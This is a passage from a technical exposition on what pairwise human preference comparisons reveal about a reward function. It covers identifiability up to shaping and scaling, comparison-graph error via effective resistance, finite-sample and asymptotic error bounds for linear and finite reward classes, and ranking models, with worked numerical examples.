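- **It can miss the open direction.** In the accuracy and length example, the constraint says that $\theta_1+\theta_2=0$. This contradicts the data and leaves $\theta_1-\theta_2$ as uncertain as before.
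- **One constraint may be too few.** Li and Xu consider four options with a free score each, plus a weight on a feature with values 0, 7, 2 and 1. Connected comparisons determine only three of the five dimensions. If the free scores sum to zero, one can still raise the feature's weight by $t$ and lower each option's score by $t$ times its feature value minus the average, 2.5. A second constraint, that the scores be orthogonal to the feature, removes this freedom.
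- **The constraint may be unnecessary and wrong.** Take options with features $(0,0)$, $(1,1)$, $(0,1)$ and $(1,0)$, and compare only the first with the second and the third with the fourth. The differences $(1,1)$ and $(1,-1)$ already span the plane. If $(1,1)$ beats $(0,0)$ 73% of the time and the other pair is even, both weights are 0.5. Forcing them to sum to zero would make both weights zero.

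The last example, whose options and pairs come from Li and Xu, also shows that a restricted reward class can relate options that the comparisons leave unconnected. The two pairs share no option, so free rewards would leave the level of one pair relative to the other undetermined. Shared weights determine it, and the model predicts that $(1,1)$ beats $(1,0)$ 62% of the time, although nobody compared those two options.

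### Potential shaping

When actions change later states, a reward may depend on the state $x$, the action $a$ and the next state $x'$. The return of a trajectory is the sum of its rewards, with the reward at step $t$ multiplied by $\gamma^t$ for a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. Potential shaping replaces $r$ with

$$r'(x,a,x') = r(x,a,x') + \gamma\,\psi(x') - \psi(x),$$

where the potential $\psi$ is any function of the state that is zero at terminal states. The potential gained on entering a state cancels on leaving it, so the return of a complete trajectory changes only by $-\psi(x_0)$, where $x_0$ is its first state.

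Consider three states, Start, Middle and End, with $\gamma = 0.9$. An agent can go straight to End or pass through Middle. Let $\psi$ be 10 at Middle and 0 elsewhere.

| | Original reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| Start to End | 4 | 4 |
| Start to Middle | 1 | 10 |
| Middle to End | 5 | −5 |
| Return of the direct route | 4 | 4 |
| Return of the route through Middle | 5.5 | 5.5 |

The reward for leaving Middle is positive originally and negative after shaping, but each route has the same return under both rewards. Setting $\psi(\text{Start}) = 3$ as well would lower both returns by 3 and leave the comparison between routes unchanged. The prompt shift is the one-step case, where the state after the response is terminal, so shaping only subtracts $\psi(x)$.

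The rank condition gives the same answer. There are three unknown rewards, and comparing the two routes determines only the combination $(1)\,r_{SM} + (0.9)\,r_{ME} - r_{SE}$, where the subscripts are the initials of the two states. Two directions remain undetermined, one for the potential at Start and one for the potential at Middle.

### What each kind of data leaves open

Skalse and colleagues worked out the remaining ambiguity in the reward for each common data source, assuming unlimited data, a correct model of the person and, for noisy choices, a known noise level. If the noise level is unknown, the ambiguity in every noisy row also includes positive scaling of the reward. "Unreachable" transitions are those that no trajectory from a starting state can contain, and "impossible" transitions have probability zero.

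| Data | What remains undetermined | Is the best policy determined in the same environment? |
|---|---|---|
| Noisy comparisons of trajectory fragments of any length | Rewards of impossible transitions | Yes |
| Noisy comparisons of complete trajectories | Potential shaping with the same potential at every starting state; unreachable transitions | Yes |
| Noiseless comparisons of fragments | Positive scaling and impossible transitions; in some environments, any order-preserving change that keeps zero at zero | Not always |
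| Noiseless comparisons of complete trajectories | At least the ambiguity of noisy ones, plus positive scaling; full extent unknown | Not always |
| Choices between lotteries over complete trajectories | Potential shaping with the same potential at every starting state; positive scaling; unreachable transitions | Yes |
| Noisily rational demonstrations | Any potential shaping; redistribution across next states; unreachable transitions | Yes |
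| Optimal demonstrations | Any change that keeps the same optimal actions in the visited states | Yes, in the visited states |

Noisy comparisons reveal more than perfect ones because the frequency of mistakes shows how much two options differ in value. Suppose three outcomes are worth 0, 1 and 3. An even gamble between the worst and the best averages 1.5, which is better than a certain 1. If the best outcome is worth only 1.5, the order of outcomes is the same, but the gamble averages 0.75, which is worse than a certain 1. Noiseless comparisons of the outcomes cannot distinguish these cases because they reveal only their order. As Skalse and colleagues acknowledge, this advantage of noise depends on knowing its exact form.

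The result in the first row also relies on a comparison that annotators in real experiments are never asked to make. Its proof compares a single step with an empty trajectory, whose return is zero, and calculates the step's reward from the win rate. If all clips have the same length and stop before the end of the episode, adding a constant to every step's reward changes no comparison. The constant can still change the best policy, because complete trajectories differ in length. In the three-state example, subtracting 2 from every step's reward gives the direct route a return of 2 and the longer route 1.7, so the direct route becomes the better one. How well rewards can be identified also depends on how people are assumed to judge clips. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (2026) cites work by Knox and colleagues in which assuming that people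 judge clips by regret, meaning how far the behaviour falls short of optimal, identifies rewards better than assuming that they add up the rewards in the clip.

Trajectory comparisons can resolve an ambiguity that demonstrations leave. A planner who chooses an action before knowing where it leads responds only to its expected reward. If an action leads to either of two states with equal probability, rewards of 2 and 0 for the two outcomes produce the same behaviour as rewards of 0 and 2. A judge comparing finished trajectories would distinguish these two reward assignments. Skalse and colleagues call the change from one assignment to the other redistribution over next states.

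Optimal demonstrations reveal much less about the reward than noisy ones. If an expert always goes through Middle, the direct route could be worth 5 or −100. The result in the table also assumes that the expert takes each optimal action at least some of the time. Without that assumption, a reward of zero everywhere explains any behaviour. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) shows that noisily rational demonstrations determine the ranking of all policies in the same environment, whereas optimal ones are guaranteed to do so only when there is a single state and two actions. The ranking matters because training rarely reaches the exact optimum, so developers want to know which imperfect policy is better.

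### Restricting the class and changing the environment

A smaller reward class can remove these ambiguities. Suppose the three rewards in the example are a single unknown weight times the known features 0.2 (Start to Middle), 1 (Middle to End) and 0.8 (Start to End). The difference in discounted features between the routes is $0.2 + 0.9 - 0.8 = 0.3$ and the return difference is 1.5, so the weight is 5 and the estimate is the original reward. But features proportional to 10, −5 and 4 would fit the same choices perfectly and give the shaped reward, so we cannot tell from the choices which class is right.

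The choice of class doesn't affect the best route until something else changes, such as the discount factor. With a discount factor of 0.5, the route through Middle returns 3.5 under the original reward and 7.5 under the shaped one, while the direct route still returns 4. The direct route is therefore best under the original reward, and the route through Middle is best under the shaped one. Observing choices under this second discount factor as well would determine the reward of the step from Middle to End, and the rewards of the other two steps would be known up to a common shift.

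With the discount unchanged, potential shaping preserves the best policy under any transition probabilities, but redistribution does not. If the action whose two outcomes were equally likely instead leads to the first state 90% of the time, its expected reward is 1.8 under one compatible reward function and 0.2 under the other. Skalse and colleagues prove that wherever the transition probabilities change, the expected reward under a compatible reward function can take any value. Skalse and Abate add that even a slight change in transitions or discounting can put a compatible reward function at the maximum possible distance from the true one. These results describe the worst case over all compatible reward functions, so they rule out a guarantee that an estimate will transfer well, but they don't show that a typical estimate transfers badly.

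Making the reward depend only on state and action eliminates redistribution but usually leaves some shaping. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) describes the resulting set of rewards for softmax behaviour, in which the probability of an action rises exponentially with its long-run value. The set includes the logarithm of the observed choice probabilities, $r(x,a) = \log \pi(a \mid x)$. Under this reward every state has a long-run value of zero, so the future never affects the choice. The reward reproduces the data perfectly, but it implies that people would make the same choices even if the transition probabilities changed.

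Economists use estimated rewards to predict how people would behave under a different policy. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe a study that estimated Danish consumers' preferences over cars under a very high tax on new ones, then used them to predict the effects of lower taxes. Such predictions need a reward that remains correct when the environment changes, so they depend on the assumptions used to select one reward from all those compatible with the observed choices.

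### Inferring reward and rationality together

The noise scale also measures rationality, since a person with little noise nearly always picks the better option. A careful person with weak preferences can therefore behave exactly like a careless one with strong preferences. *Blind Inverse Game Theory* (Virk, Amaglobeli and Syed, 2025) studies this problem in two-player zero-sum games where both players choose noisily and the payoffs are linear in features with weights $\theta$. The equilibrium conditions are $X\theta = s\,y$, where $X$ contains average feature differences, $y$ contains log-ratios of choice probabilities and $s$ is the noise scale. Any multiple of a solution $(\theta, s)$ is also a solution.

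They fix the length of $\theta$ at 1 and prove that the data then identify both unknowns exactly when $X$ has full column rank and play is not uniformly random. Under uniform play, $y = 0$ and the data reveal no preference. Their estimator finds $\theta/s$ by least squares and rescales it. If the assumed length is wrong, the estimated noise is wrong by the same factor, but the relative weights of the features are unaffected. In simulations, the error in those weights stayed low for assumed lengths from a tenth of the true length to ten times the true length. The length constraint thus sets a unit of measurement and does not reveal how rational the players are. This is enough for many purposes, since Skalse and Abate show that assuming the wrong noise level for a noisily rational demonstrator does not change the inferred ranking of policies in the same environment.

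The problem is much worse if the form of irrationality is unknown too. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person by a reward and a planner, which is any rule that turns rewards into behaviour. Every reward is then compatible with every behaviour, since some planner ignores the reward and always produces the behaviour observed. They list three degenerate explanations that fit anyone perfectly:

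- The person wants nothing, and the planner simply outputs what they do.
- The person wants to do exactly what they do, and succeeds at every step.
- The person wants to avoid doing exactly what they do, and fails at every step.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring simple explanations does not exclude these three, because each is only slightly more complex than the behaviour itself, while a realistic account of human biases is more complex. Reversing both the planner and the reward in any explanation also gives another explanation of about the same complexity, with the opposite preferences. Their argument is partly informal, since complexity depends on the programming language used to measure it, and some contrived languages would favour the realistic account.

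The same reversal exists for pairwise comparisons. A 70% win rate fits a reward difference of 0.85 and a judge who tends to pick the better option, or a difference of −0.85 and a judge who tends to pick the worse one. The Bradley–Terry model excludes the second case by assumption. An analyst who knows that one answer is better by 1 unit, which the choices alone can't show, can estimate the judge's noise from that pair. A 73% win rate implies $s = 1$, and 62% implies $s = 2$. Applying this estimate to other pairs assumes that the judge is equally reliable on them.

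## Error bounds for linear reward classes

Suppose the comparisons identify the weights $\theta^*$ of a linear reward. How close to them is the estimate $\hat\theta$ after $n$ comparisons? The standard answer comes from Zhu and colleagues, who adapted a 2015 analysis by Shah and colleagues of free scores. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\|\hat\theta - \theta^*\|_{W + \lambda I} \;\le\; C\sqrt{\frac{d + \log(1/\delta)}{\gamma^2 n} + \lambda B^2}.$$

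- $W = \frac1n\sum_i z_i z_i^\top$ is the covariance of the compared feature differences, and $\|v\|_A$ means $\sqrt{v^\top A v}$.
- $d$ is the number of weights, $\delta$ is the accepted chance of failure and $C$ is an unspecified universal constant.
- $B$ is the estimator's bound on the length of $\theta$.
- $\gamma$ is the curvature constant, the link function's smallest slope within the allowed range.
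- $\lambda > 0$ belongs to the analysis and not to the estimator, which has no penalty. If $W$ is invertible, $\lambda$ can be zero. Otherwise, setting it to $(d+\log(1/\delta))/(B^2\gamma^2 n)$ makes the two terms equal.

The bound assumes that the Bradley–Terry model holds, the answers are independent and the features are exact. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (Zolnouri and Cayci, 2026) drops the last assumption. In its setting, the learner cannot see the true state and computes features from beliefs about it, using a learned model of the environment. The resulting bound has an extra term for errors in that model, and collecting more comparisons does not remove this term.

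### The proof

Write $\eta = \hat\theta - \theta^*$, and take $W$ to be invertible and $\lambda = 0$.

The first step shows that the gradient is small at the truth. It equals $\frac1n\sum_i \varepsilon_i z_i$, where $\varepsilon_i = \sigma(\theta^{*\top}z_i) - y_i$ has mean zero and variance at most $\frac14$. The errors are independent, so the cross terms vanish and

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\nabla L_n(\theta^*)\|^2_{W^{-1}} \;\le\; \frac{1}{4n^2}\sum_{i=1}^n z_i^\top W^{-1} z_i \;=\; \frac{d}{4n}.$$

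The equality holds because the sum is $n$ times the trace of $W^{-1}W$. A concentration inequality for quadratic forms turns this average into a bound of order $(d+\log(1/\delta))/n$ that holds with probability $1-\delta$.

The second step is strong convexity. Every allowed $\theta$ has $\sigma'(\theta^\top z_i) \ge \gamma$, so the Hessian is at least $\gamma W$ and

$$L_n(\hat\theta) \;\ge\; L_n(\theta^*) + \nabla L_n(\theta^*)^\top\eta + \tfrac{\gamma}{2}\|\eta\|_W^2 .$$

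Finally, the estimate minimises the loss, so $L_n(\hat\theta) \le L_n(\theta^*)$. Combining the two inequalities and applying Cauchy–Schwarz gives

$$\tfrac{\gamma}{2}\|\eta\|_W^2 \;\le\; -\nabla L_n(\theta^*)^\top \eta \;\le\; \|\nabla L_n(\theta^*)\|_{W^{-1}}\,\|\eta\|_W .$$

Dividing by $\|\eta\|_W$ gives $\|\eta\|_W \le \frac{2}{\gamma}\|\nabla L_n(\theta^*)\|_{W^{-1}}$, so $\mathbb{E}\|\eta\|_W^2 \le d/(\gamma^2 n)$. If $W$ is singular, the same argument works with $W+\lambda I$. The extra term $\lambda\|\eta\|^2$ is at most $4\lambda B^2$, because both weight vectors have length at most $B$.

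### What the norm leaves uncontrolled

The squared norm $\|\eta\|_W^2 = \frac1n\sum_i (z_i^\top\eta)^2$ is the average squared error in the reward difference over the comparisons in the dataset. It doesn't measure the error in differences that nobody compared. In the earlier example, where the more accurate response was always longer by the same amount, an estimate could put the weight on accuracy 5 too high and the weight on length 5 too low and still have zero error in this norm. The $\lambda$ term doesn't help, because in such a direction the bound only limits the error to a multiple of $B$, which was already assumed.

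Directions that people rarely compare are nearly as bad. For a new pair with feature difference $z$, the error is at most $\|z\|_{W^{-1}}\|\eta\|_W$. In the four-action problem of Zhu and colleagues, $n-1$ comparisons inform one weight and a single comparison informs another. An error of 3 in the second weight adds $9/n$ to the squared norm, or 0.009 when $n = 1{,}000$. For that weight $\|z\|_{W^{-1}} = \sqrt n$, which cancels the $1/\sqrt n$ in the bound, so the guarantee does not improve as $n$ grows. In their simulations with 10 to 500 comparisons, the error measured in the $W$-norm shrank but the greedy policy remained poor.

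Converting the bound into Euclidean distance also loosens it, because the conversion divides by the smallest eigenvalue of $W$, as if every direction were as badly covered as the worst one. Suppose $W$ has 99 eigenvalues equal to 1 and one equal to 0.01. The conversion gives a squared error proportional to $100/0.01 = 10{,}000$, whereas adding up the error direction by direction gives the trace of $W^{-1}$, which is 199. Li and Xu prove that the maximum-likelihood estimate achieves the smaller error, up to logarithms and a factor for lopsided comparisons, once the sample is large enough. A nearly singular $W$ makes the error larger but does not by itself make the required sample size extremely large.

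### The curvature constant

For the logistic link, if reward differences can reach $D$, then

$$\gamma = \sigma'(D) = \frac{1}{2 + e^{-D} + e^{D}} .$$

Zhu and colleagues state their lemma with $D = LB$, where $L$ bounds the length of each feature vector, but their proof gives $D = 2LB$, the largest reward difference that the two bounds allow. $D = LB$ is correct if $L$ instead bounds the length of the feature differences. The factor of 2 matters a great deal because the number of comparisons the bound requires grows as $1/\gamma^2$.

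| | $\gamma$ at $LB=1$ | $\gamma$ at $LB=5$ | Increase in comparisons required |
|---|---|---|---|
| $D = LB$ | 0.197 | 0.0066 | about 875 times |
| $D = 2LB$ | 0.105 | 0.000045 | about 5.3 million times |

Trajectories make this worse because their rewards add up over steps. If rewards can differ by 1 at each step, the total rewards of two ten-step trajectories can differ by 10, which gives $\gamma = 0.000045$.

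Part of this dependence is real. When the true difference between two responses is 5, the worse one wins only 0.67% of the time, and the size of the difference can be estimated only from how often these upsets occur. A thousand comparisons contain about seven upsets, so the standard error of the estimated difference is about 0.39, compared with 0.07 when the true difference is 1.

But the proof pays for the rarity of upsets twice. If the true difference is $\Delta$, the noise in the gradient has variance $\sigma'(\Delta)/n$ and the curvature is $\sigma'(\Delta)$, so the variance of the estimate is roughly

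$$\frac{\sigma'(\Delta)/n}{\sigma'(\Delta)^2} = \frac{1}{n\,\sigma'(\Delta)} .$$

The proof replaces the noise variance with its largest possible value and the curvature with its smallest, although a lopsided pair makes both small. This gives $1/\gamma^2$ where $1/\gamma$ would suffice. With $1/\gamma$, going from $LB = 1$ to $LB = 5$ multiplies the requirement by about 30 if $D = LB$, and by about 2,300 if $D = 2LB$. These figures still assume the compared pairs are as lopsided as the bound allows. If most pairs are close in reward, the actual error depends little on $\gamma$.

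The results of Li and Xu support this reading. Let $M$ be the largest true odds in any comparison, so that $\gamma$ is roughly $1/M$ when the bound on differences is tight. Under their version of the Cramér–Rao bound, any estimator that is unbiased near the truth has a squared error of at least $z^\top \mathcal{I}^{-1} z / n$ in the reward difference for $z$, where $\mathcal{I}$ is the Fisher information, the expected Hessian at the truth. This lower bound grows in proportion to $M$ if the relevant comparisons are all lopsided. They also bound the maximum-likelihood estimate's largest squared error over compared pairs from above. The leading term of that bound is $M\mu d\log m/n$, up to a constant, where $m$ is the number of options and $\mu$ is the coherence level, so it is also proportional to $M$, not $M^2$.

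Li and Xu also derive minimax lower bounds on the worst-case error of every estimator over true rewards with odds up to $M$. For large enough $n$, the squared Euclidean error is at least of order $\mathrm{tr}(W^{-1})/n$, and the largest squared error over compared pairs is at least of order $\mu d/n$. These bounds match the upper bounds in their dependence on $d$, $n$ and the choice of comparisons, but they do not contain $M$, so a gap of about a factor $M$ remains. Some dependence on $M$ is unavoidable, because Li and Xu prove that for any fixed $n$ the worst-case error of every estimator tends to infinity as $M$ does.

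The sharper upper bound applies only when $n$ is above the threshold that guarantees a finite estimate, and this threshold grows as $M^3$. The bound of Zhu and colleagues holds for every $n$.

The bound $d/(\gamma^2 n)$ can be loose. With $d = 768$, the feature dimension of the small GPT-2, and reward differences of at most 2, it requires about 279,000 comparisons to bring the root-mean-square error over compared pairs down to 0.5. The large-sample variance implies between 12,000 and 29,000, depending on how far the preference probabilities are from 1/2.

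### Free scores and the comparison graph

When each item has its own free score, $nW$ is the Laplacian of the comparison graph. Each diagonal entry is the number of comparisons involving that item, and each off-diagonal entry is minus the number of comparisons between the two items. If the graph is connected, the only zero eigenvalue corresponds to adding the same constant to every score, and the central bound holds with $\lambda = 0$ for scores that sum to zero.

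Han and colleagues explain the error by analogy with an electrical network. If judges compare two items $k$ times and one wins with probability $p$, the pair corresponds to a resistor with resistance $1/(kp(1-p))$. The variance of the estimated difference between any two items is approximately the effective resistance between them, so it accumulates along a chain of comparisons and falls when parallel chains connect the same two items.

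In the running example, A beats B in 8 of 10 comparisons and B beats C in 7 of 10. The resistances are $1/1.6 = 0.625$ and $1/2.1 = 0.476$, which add up to a variance of 1.10 for the estimated difference between A and C, or a standard error of 1.05. Ten direct comparisons of A with C would add a parallel route and cut the standard error to 0.75 if A won at the predicted rate of 90%.

The shape of the comparison graph can affect the error as much as the number of comparisons. Suppose ten items are about equally good and the budget is 90 comparisons. If judges compare only neighbours in a chain, ten times each, the estimated reward difference between the two end items has a standard error of 1.90. If they compare every pair twice, the estimated difference between any two items has a standard error of 0.63.

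These variances are large-sample approximations, and when the number of items $m$ grows along with the data, someone has to show that the remaining error is small. Han and colleagues did this in October 2026 for general comparison graphs. Let $R_{ij}$ be the effective resistance between items $i$ and $j$, and let $\lambda_2$ be the smallest nonzero eigenvalue of the Laplacian weighted in the same way. If the true scores stay within a fixed range and $\lambda_2$ grows faster than $(\log m)^2$, then for large $m$, with probability at least $1 - 1/m^2$, every pair satisfies

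$$\big|(\hat r_i - \hat r_j) - (r^*_i - r^*_j)\big| \;\le\; C\left(\sqrt{R_{ij}\log m} + \frac{(\log m)^2}{\lambda_2}\right),$$

where $C$ depends only on the range. The first term is specific to the pair and the second reflects how well the whole graph is connected. Some earlier bounds got worse when a few items had far more comparisons than the rest, and others needed conditions that were hard to check. This one needs neither. It is a result about large $m$, however. With ten items $(\log m)^2$ is already 5.3, and $\lambda_2$ is 5 in the design that compares every pair twice.

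If judges compare each pair at most once and the graph is well connected, the resistance, before the adjustment for lopsided pairs, is close to $1/d_i + 1/d_j$, where $d_i$ is the number of comparisons involving item $i$. So the error for a pair depends mostly on how often each of its two items appears. For a random design that includes each pair independently with probability at least $p$, the largest error over all pairs is of order

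$$\sqrt{\frac{\log m}{mp}} + \frac{(\log m)^2}{mp}.$$

The second term in the general bound can reflect a real error. Suppose judges compare two central items $k$ times with each of the other $m-2$ items, but never with each other. The resistance between the two central items is proportional to $1/(mk)$, so the noise in their estimated difference vanishes as $m$ grows, even if $k$ stays fixed, but the bias remains. Let $k = 1$, and let the true odds between the central items be 4 to 1. Only the outer items that beat one central item and lost to the other carry information about the difference. The stronger central item won in 80% of these cases. The fitted score of each such outer item lies halfway between the two central scores, so half the estimated difference must correspond to odds of 4 to 1, and the estimated odds between the central items converge to 16 to 1. The theorem excludes this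 case by requiring $k$ to grow. Han and colleagues use the same kind of design to show that their bound is tight up to logarithmic factors.

### Rankings of several responses

A judge can also rank $K$ responses to a prompt. The Plackett–Luce model treats a ranking as a sequence of choices: the judge picks the best of all $K$ responses, then the best of those left, and so on. At each stage the probability of picking a response is proportional to $e^{r}$, so

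$$P(a_1 \succ a_2 \succ \dots \succ a_K) = \prod_{j=1}^{K-1} \frac{e^{r(a_j)}}{\sum_{k=j}^{K} e^{r(a_k)}} .$$

For three responses with $e^{r}$ equal to 4, 2 and 1, the correct order has probability $\frac47 \times \frac23 \approx 38\%$. With $K=2$ the formula reduces to the Bradley–Terry model.

One can maximise this likelihood directly, or split each ranking into its $K(K-1)/2$ pairs and fit a Bradley–Terry model to them, as the developers of InstructGPT did. Splitting wrongly treats the pairs as independent. In the example, three independent comparisons would form a cycle 18% of the time, but a ranking cannot contain a cycle. The split estimator still converges to the true weights, because each pair taken alone follows the Bradley–Terry model.

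Zhu and colleagues prove finite-sample bounds for both methods. Their bound for the full likelihood has an extra factor of $K^4$ under the square root, which makes it look worse, but they attribute this to a loose proof. The asymptotic variances point the other way. With $n$ rankings, the full-likelihood estimate has covariance $\mathcal{I}_K^{-1}/n$, where

$$\mathcal{I}_K = \mathbb{E}\sum_{j=1}^{K-1} \mathrm{Cov}_j(\phi)$$

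and $\mathrm{Cov}_j(\phi)$ is the covariance of the features of the response picked at stage $j$, given which responses are left. (The formula printed in their paper counts each pair twice and so gives double this information.) The split estimate has covariance $H^{-1}VH^{-1}/n$, where $H$ is the expected Hessian of the split loss for one ranking and $V$ is the covariance of its gradient. This is never smaller than $\mathcal{I}_K^{-1}/n$.

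When all the responses have the same true reward, one ranking is equivalent to $2(K - 1 - \frac12 - \dots - \frac1K)$ independent comparisons of random pairs under the full likelihood, and to $\frac{3K(K-1)}{2(K+1)}$ under splitting, whatever the features are.

| Responses ranked | Pairs in the ranking | Worth under full likelihood | Worth under splitting | Coverage of a naive 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
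| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 95% |
| 4 | 6 | 3.8 | 3.6 | 87% |
| 9 | 36 | 12.3 | 10.8 | 72% |

A ranking of nine responses contains 36 pairs but only about as much information as 12 separate comparisons. Splitting the ranking into pairs loses little of that information. The greater danger is that software treating the 36 pairs as independent produces intervals that are too narrow. The last column gives their large-sample coverage. Using the covariance $H^{-1}VH^{-1}/n$ corrects the intervals.

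Zhu and colleagues compared the two methods in a simulation with $K = 4$ and $K = 9$, using 10 to 500 rankings. They drew the features and the true weights from three-dimensional normal distributions. Both estimates converged, but the full-likelihood estimate had a smaller error, and its advantage was larger at $K = 9$, consistent with the table.

The full likelihood relies on a stronger assumption, Luce's choice axiom, which says that the relative chance of picking one response over another does not depend on what else is available. Fang and colleagues note that critics consider the axiom too restrictive. For instance, a near-copy of one response may draw choices mainly from the original. Splitting requires only that each pair follow the Bradley–Terry model, and this robustness may well justify losing 6% to 12% of the information. People also find long rankings hard to produce, and Zhu and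 colleagues cite advice to include no more than seven options.

### Confidence intervals

For a fixed number of weights and a growing number of comparisons, $\sqrt n(\hat\theta - \theta^*)$ approaches a normal distribution with covariance $\mathcal{I}^{-1}$. An approximate 95% interval for the reward difference between two responses with feature difference $z$ is therefore

$$z^\top\hat\theta \;\pm\; 1.96\sqrt{\frac{z^\top \big[\nabla^2 L_n(\hat\theta)\big]^{-1} z}{n}} .$$

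Unlike the central bound, this interval has no unknown constant and uses the actual curvature of the data instead of the worst case. In the example with 70 wins in 100, it runs from 0.42 to 1.27, or a win rate between 60% and 78%. For A against C in the running example, it runs from 0.18 to 4.29, so the win rate, predicted to be 90%, could be anywhere from 54% to 99%. The normal approximation is also rough with only twenty comparisons.

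The second-order bias in the error expansion of Li and Xu is also a problem when there are many weights. In their bounds on the largest error over compared pairs, the noise is of order $\sqrt{M\mu d\log m/n}$ and the bias is of order $M\mu d^{3/2}/n$. The bias is guaranteed to be smaller than the noise only when $n$ exceeds roughly $M\mu d^2/\log m$. For the 12,288 features of GPT-3, $d^2$ is about 151 million. With fewer comparisons, an interval can be centred on the wrong value even if its width is correct. Li and Xu cite older work by Portnoy, in which the likelihood-ratio statistic becomes approximately normal once $n$ is large compared with $d^{3/2}$, while approximate normality for a single linear combination of the weights can require more data.

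Han and colleagues prove that, for free scores on a large graph, the estimated difference between the scores of two items chosen in advance is approximately normal with variance $R_{ij}$ if $\lambda_2^2 R_{ij}$ grows faster than $(\log m)^4$. An analyst can calculate $R_{ij}$ from the estimated scores. The condition can hold for some pairs in a graph and fail for others. For the two central items above, it requires $k$ to grow faster than $m$, because otherwise the bias may exceed the noise.

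All of these intervals assume that every judge is equally reliable. Liu, Lu and Sun (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, let reliability vary with what is known about the annotator, such as age or education. An annotator with characteristics $c$ prefers the first response with probability

$$\sigma\big(s(c)\,\theta^\top z\big), \qquad s(c) = \psi_0(c) + \alpha^\top\psi(c),$$

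where $\psi_0$ and $\psi$ are known functions and $\alpha$ is unknown. The fixed part $\psi_0$ sets the scale, which comparisons alone leave open. A negative $s(c)$ describes someone who tends to pick the worse response. Reliability matters a lot for precision. When two responses are close, a judgement carries information proportional to $s(c)^2$, so one from an annotator with $s = 2$ is worth 16 from an annotator with $s = 0.5$.

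The loss is convex in $\theta$ for fixed $\alpha$ and in $\alpha$ for fixed $\theta$, but not in both together. Liu and colleagues therefore alternate gradient steps between the two. They prove that the result is asymptotically normal if the algorithm starts close enough to the truth and the two sets of parameters interact weakly. The covariance of $\hat\theta$ is $S/n$ with

$$S = \big(\mathcal{I}_{\theta\theta} - \mathcal{I}_{\theta\alpha}\,\mathcal{I}_{\alpha\alpha}^{-1}\,\mathcal{I}_{\alpha\theta}\big)^{-1},$$

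where the blocks come from the joint Fisher information. The subtracted term is the price of not knowing the annotators' reliability, and it makes the intervals wider.

In 2,000 simulated trials where annotators followed the assumed model exactly, nominal 95% intervals for the parameters covered the truth 95.8%, 94.8% and 95.2% of the time with 200, 400 and 600 comparisons. The intervals were wide, with an average length of 1.26 at 600 comparisons. The true parameters lay between 0.25 and 0.5, so an interval of that length centred on any of them would include zero.

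The test of whether one answer is better than another uses the wrong variance. It adds the variances of the two estimated rewards, on the grounds that the answers come from different language models and are therefore independent. But both estimates use the same $\hat\theta$, so their errors are correlated. The variance of the difference is $z^\top S z/n$, where $z$ is the difference between the two answers' feature vectors. If the feature vectors are $(10, 1)$ and $(10, 0)$ and $S$ is the identity matrix, adding the variances gives $201/n$, while the correct value is $1/n$. The test would then miss many real differences.

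## Error bounds for general and neural-network reward classes

The bounds for linear rewards limit the error in the estimated weights. Weight error doesn't work as a measure for most neural networks, because very different weights can produce the same reward function. Analyses of general classes instead compare the choice probabilities that candidate reward functions imply, and they measure the size of a class by how many distinguishable candidates it contains.

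### A finite class

Suppose the class has $N$ candidates, including the true reward $r^*$, and the Bradley–Terry model holds. For comparison $i$, let $p_i$ be the probability that candidate $r$ gives to a win for the first option, and let $p_i^*$ be the true probability. The squared Hellinger distance between the two predictions is

$$h_i^2 = \big(\sqrt{p_i}-\sqrt{p_i^*}\big)^2 + \big(\sqrt{1-p_i}-\sqrt{1-p_i^*}\big)^2 .$$

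The first step shows that a wrong candidate rarely explains the data as well as the truth does. If $P_r(y_i)$ is the probability of the observed answer under $r$, then

$$\mathbb{E}\sqrt{\frac{P_r(y_i)}{P_{r^*}(y_i)}} = \sqrt{p_i p_i^*} + \sqrt{(1-p_i)(1-p_i^*)} = 1 - \tfrac12 h_i^2 \le e^{-h_i^2/2}.$$

The answers are independent, so multiplying over all $n$ comparisons gives

$$\mathbb{E}\exp\!\Big(\tfrac12\big[\ell_n(r)-\ell_n(r^*)\big]\Big) \le \exp\!\Big(-\tfrac12\sum_{i=1}^n h_i^2\Big).$$

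By Markov's inequality, a positive random variable exceeds $N/\delta$ times its mean with probability at most $\delta/N$. Except with that probability,

$$\ell_n(r)-\ell_n(r^*) \le 2\log(N/\delta) - \sum_{i=1}^n h_i^2 .$$

The second step is a union bound. With probability at least $1-\delta$, this inequality holds for all $N$ candidates, including the estimate $\hat r$. Since $\hat r$ maximises the likelihood, the left side is nonnegative for $\hat r$, so the sum of its squared distances is at most $2\log(N/\delta)$.

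The third step inverts the link function. The error in each probability is at most $h_i$, and the error in each reward difference is at most the error in the probability divided by the curvature constant $\gamma$. Writing $\Delta_i(r)$ for the reward difference in comparison $i$, we get

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \big(\Delta_i(\hat r)-\Delta_i(r^*)\big)^2 \le \frac{2\log(N/\delta)}{\gamma^2 n}.$$

If $N = 1{,}000$, $\delta = 0.05$, $n = 10{,}000$ and rewards lie between 0 and 1, then $\log(N/\delta) = 9.90$ and the root-mean-square error in the probabilities is at most 0.045. Reward differences can't exceed 1, so $\gamma = 0.197$ and the root-mean-square error in the reward differences is at most 0.23. Increasing $N$ to a million would raise the latter bound only to 0.29, because the bound depends on $N$ through its logarithm.

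Wu and colleagues derive a bound of this kind for rewards between 0 and 1, but two of their constants are too small. They bound the slope of the link from below by $1/(2e) \approx 0.184$, then multiply the squared probability error by $2e$ to get the squared reward error. The factor should be $(2e)^2$ because the errors are squared. This correction alone raises the root-mean-square bound in the example from 0.07 to 0.17. An earlier lemma in the same proof applies the first step to the likelihood ratio instead of its square root. The step fails there because the ratio has a mean of exactly 1 under the truth. Using the square root doubles the bound on the squared error, which raises the root-mean-square bound to 0.24 with their slope bound, or 0.23 with the exact minimum slope. These corrections change the constants in their theorems but not the rates.

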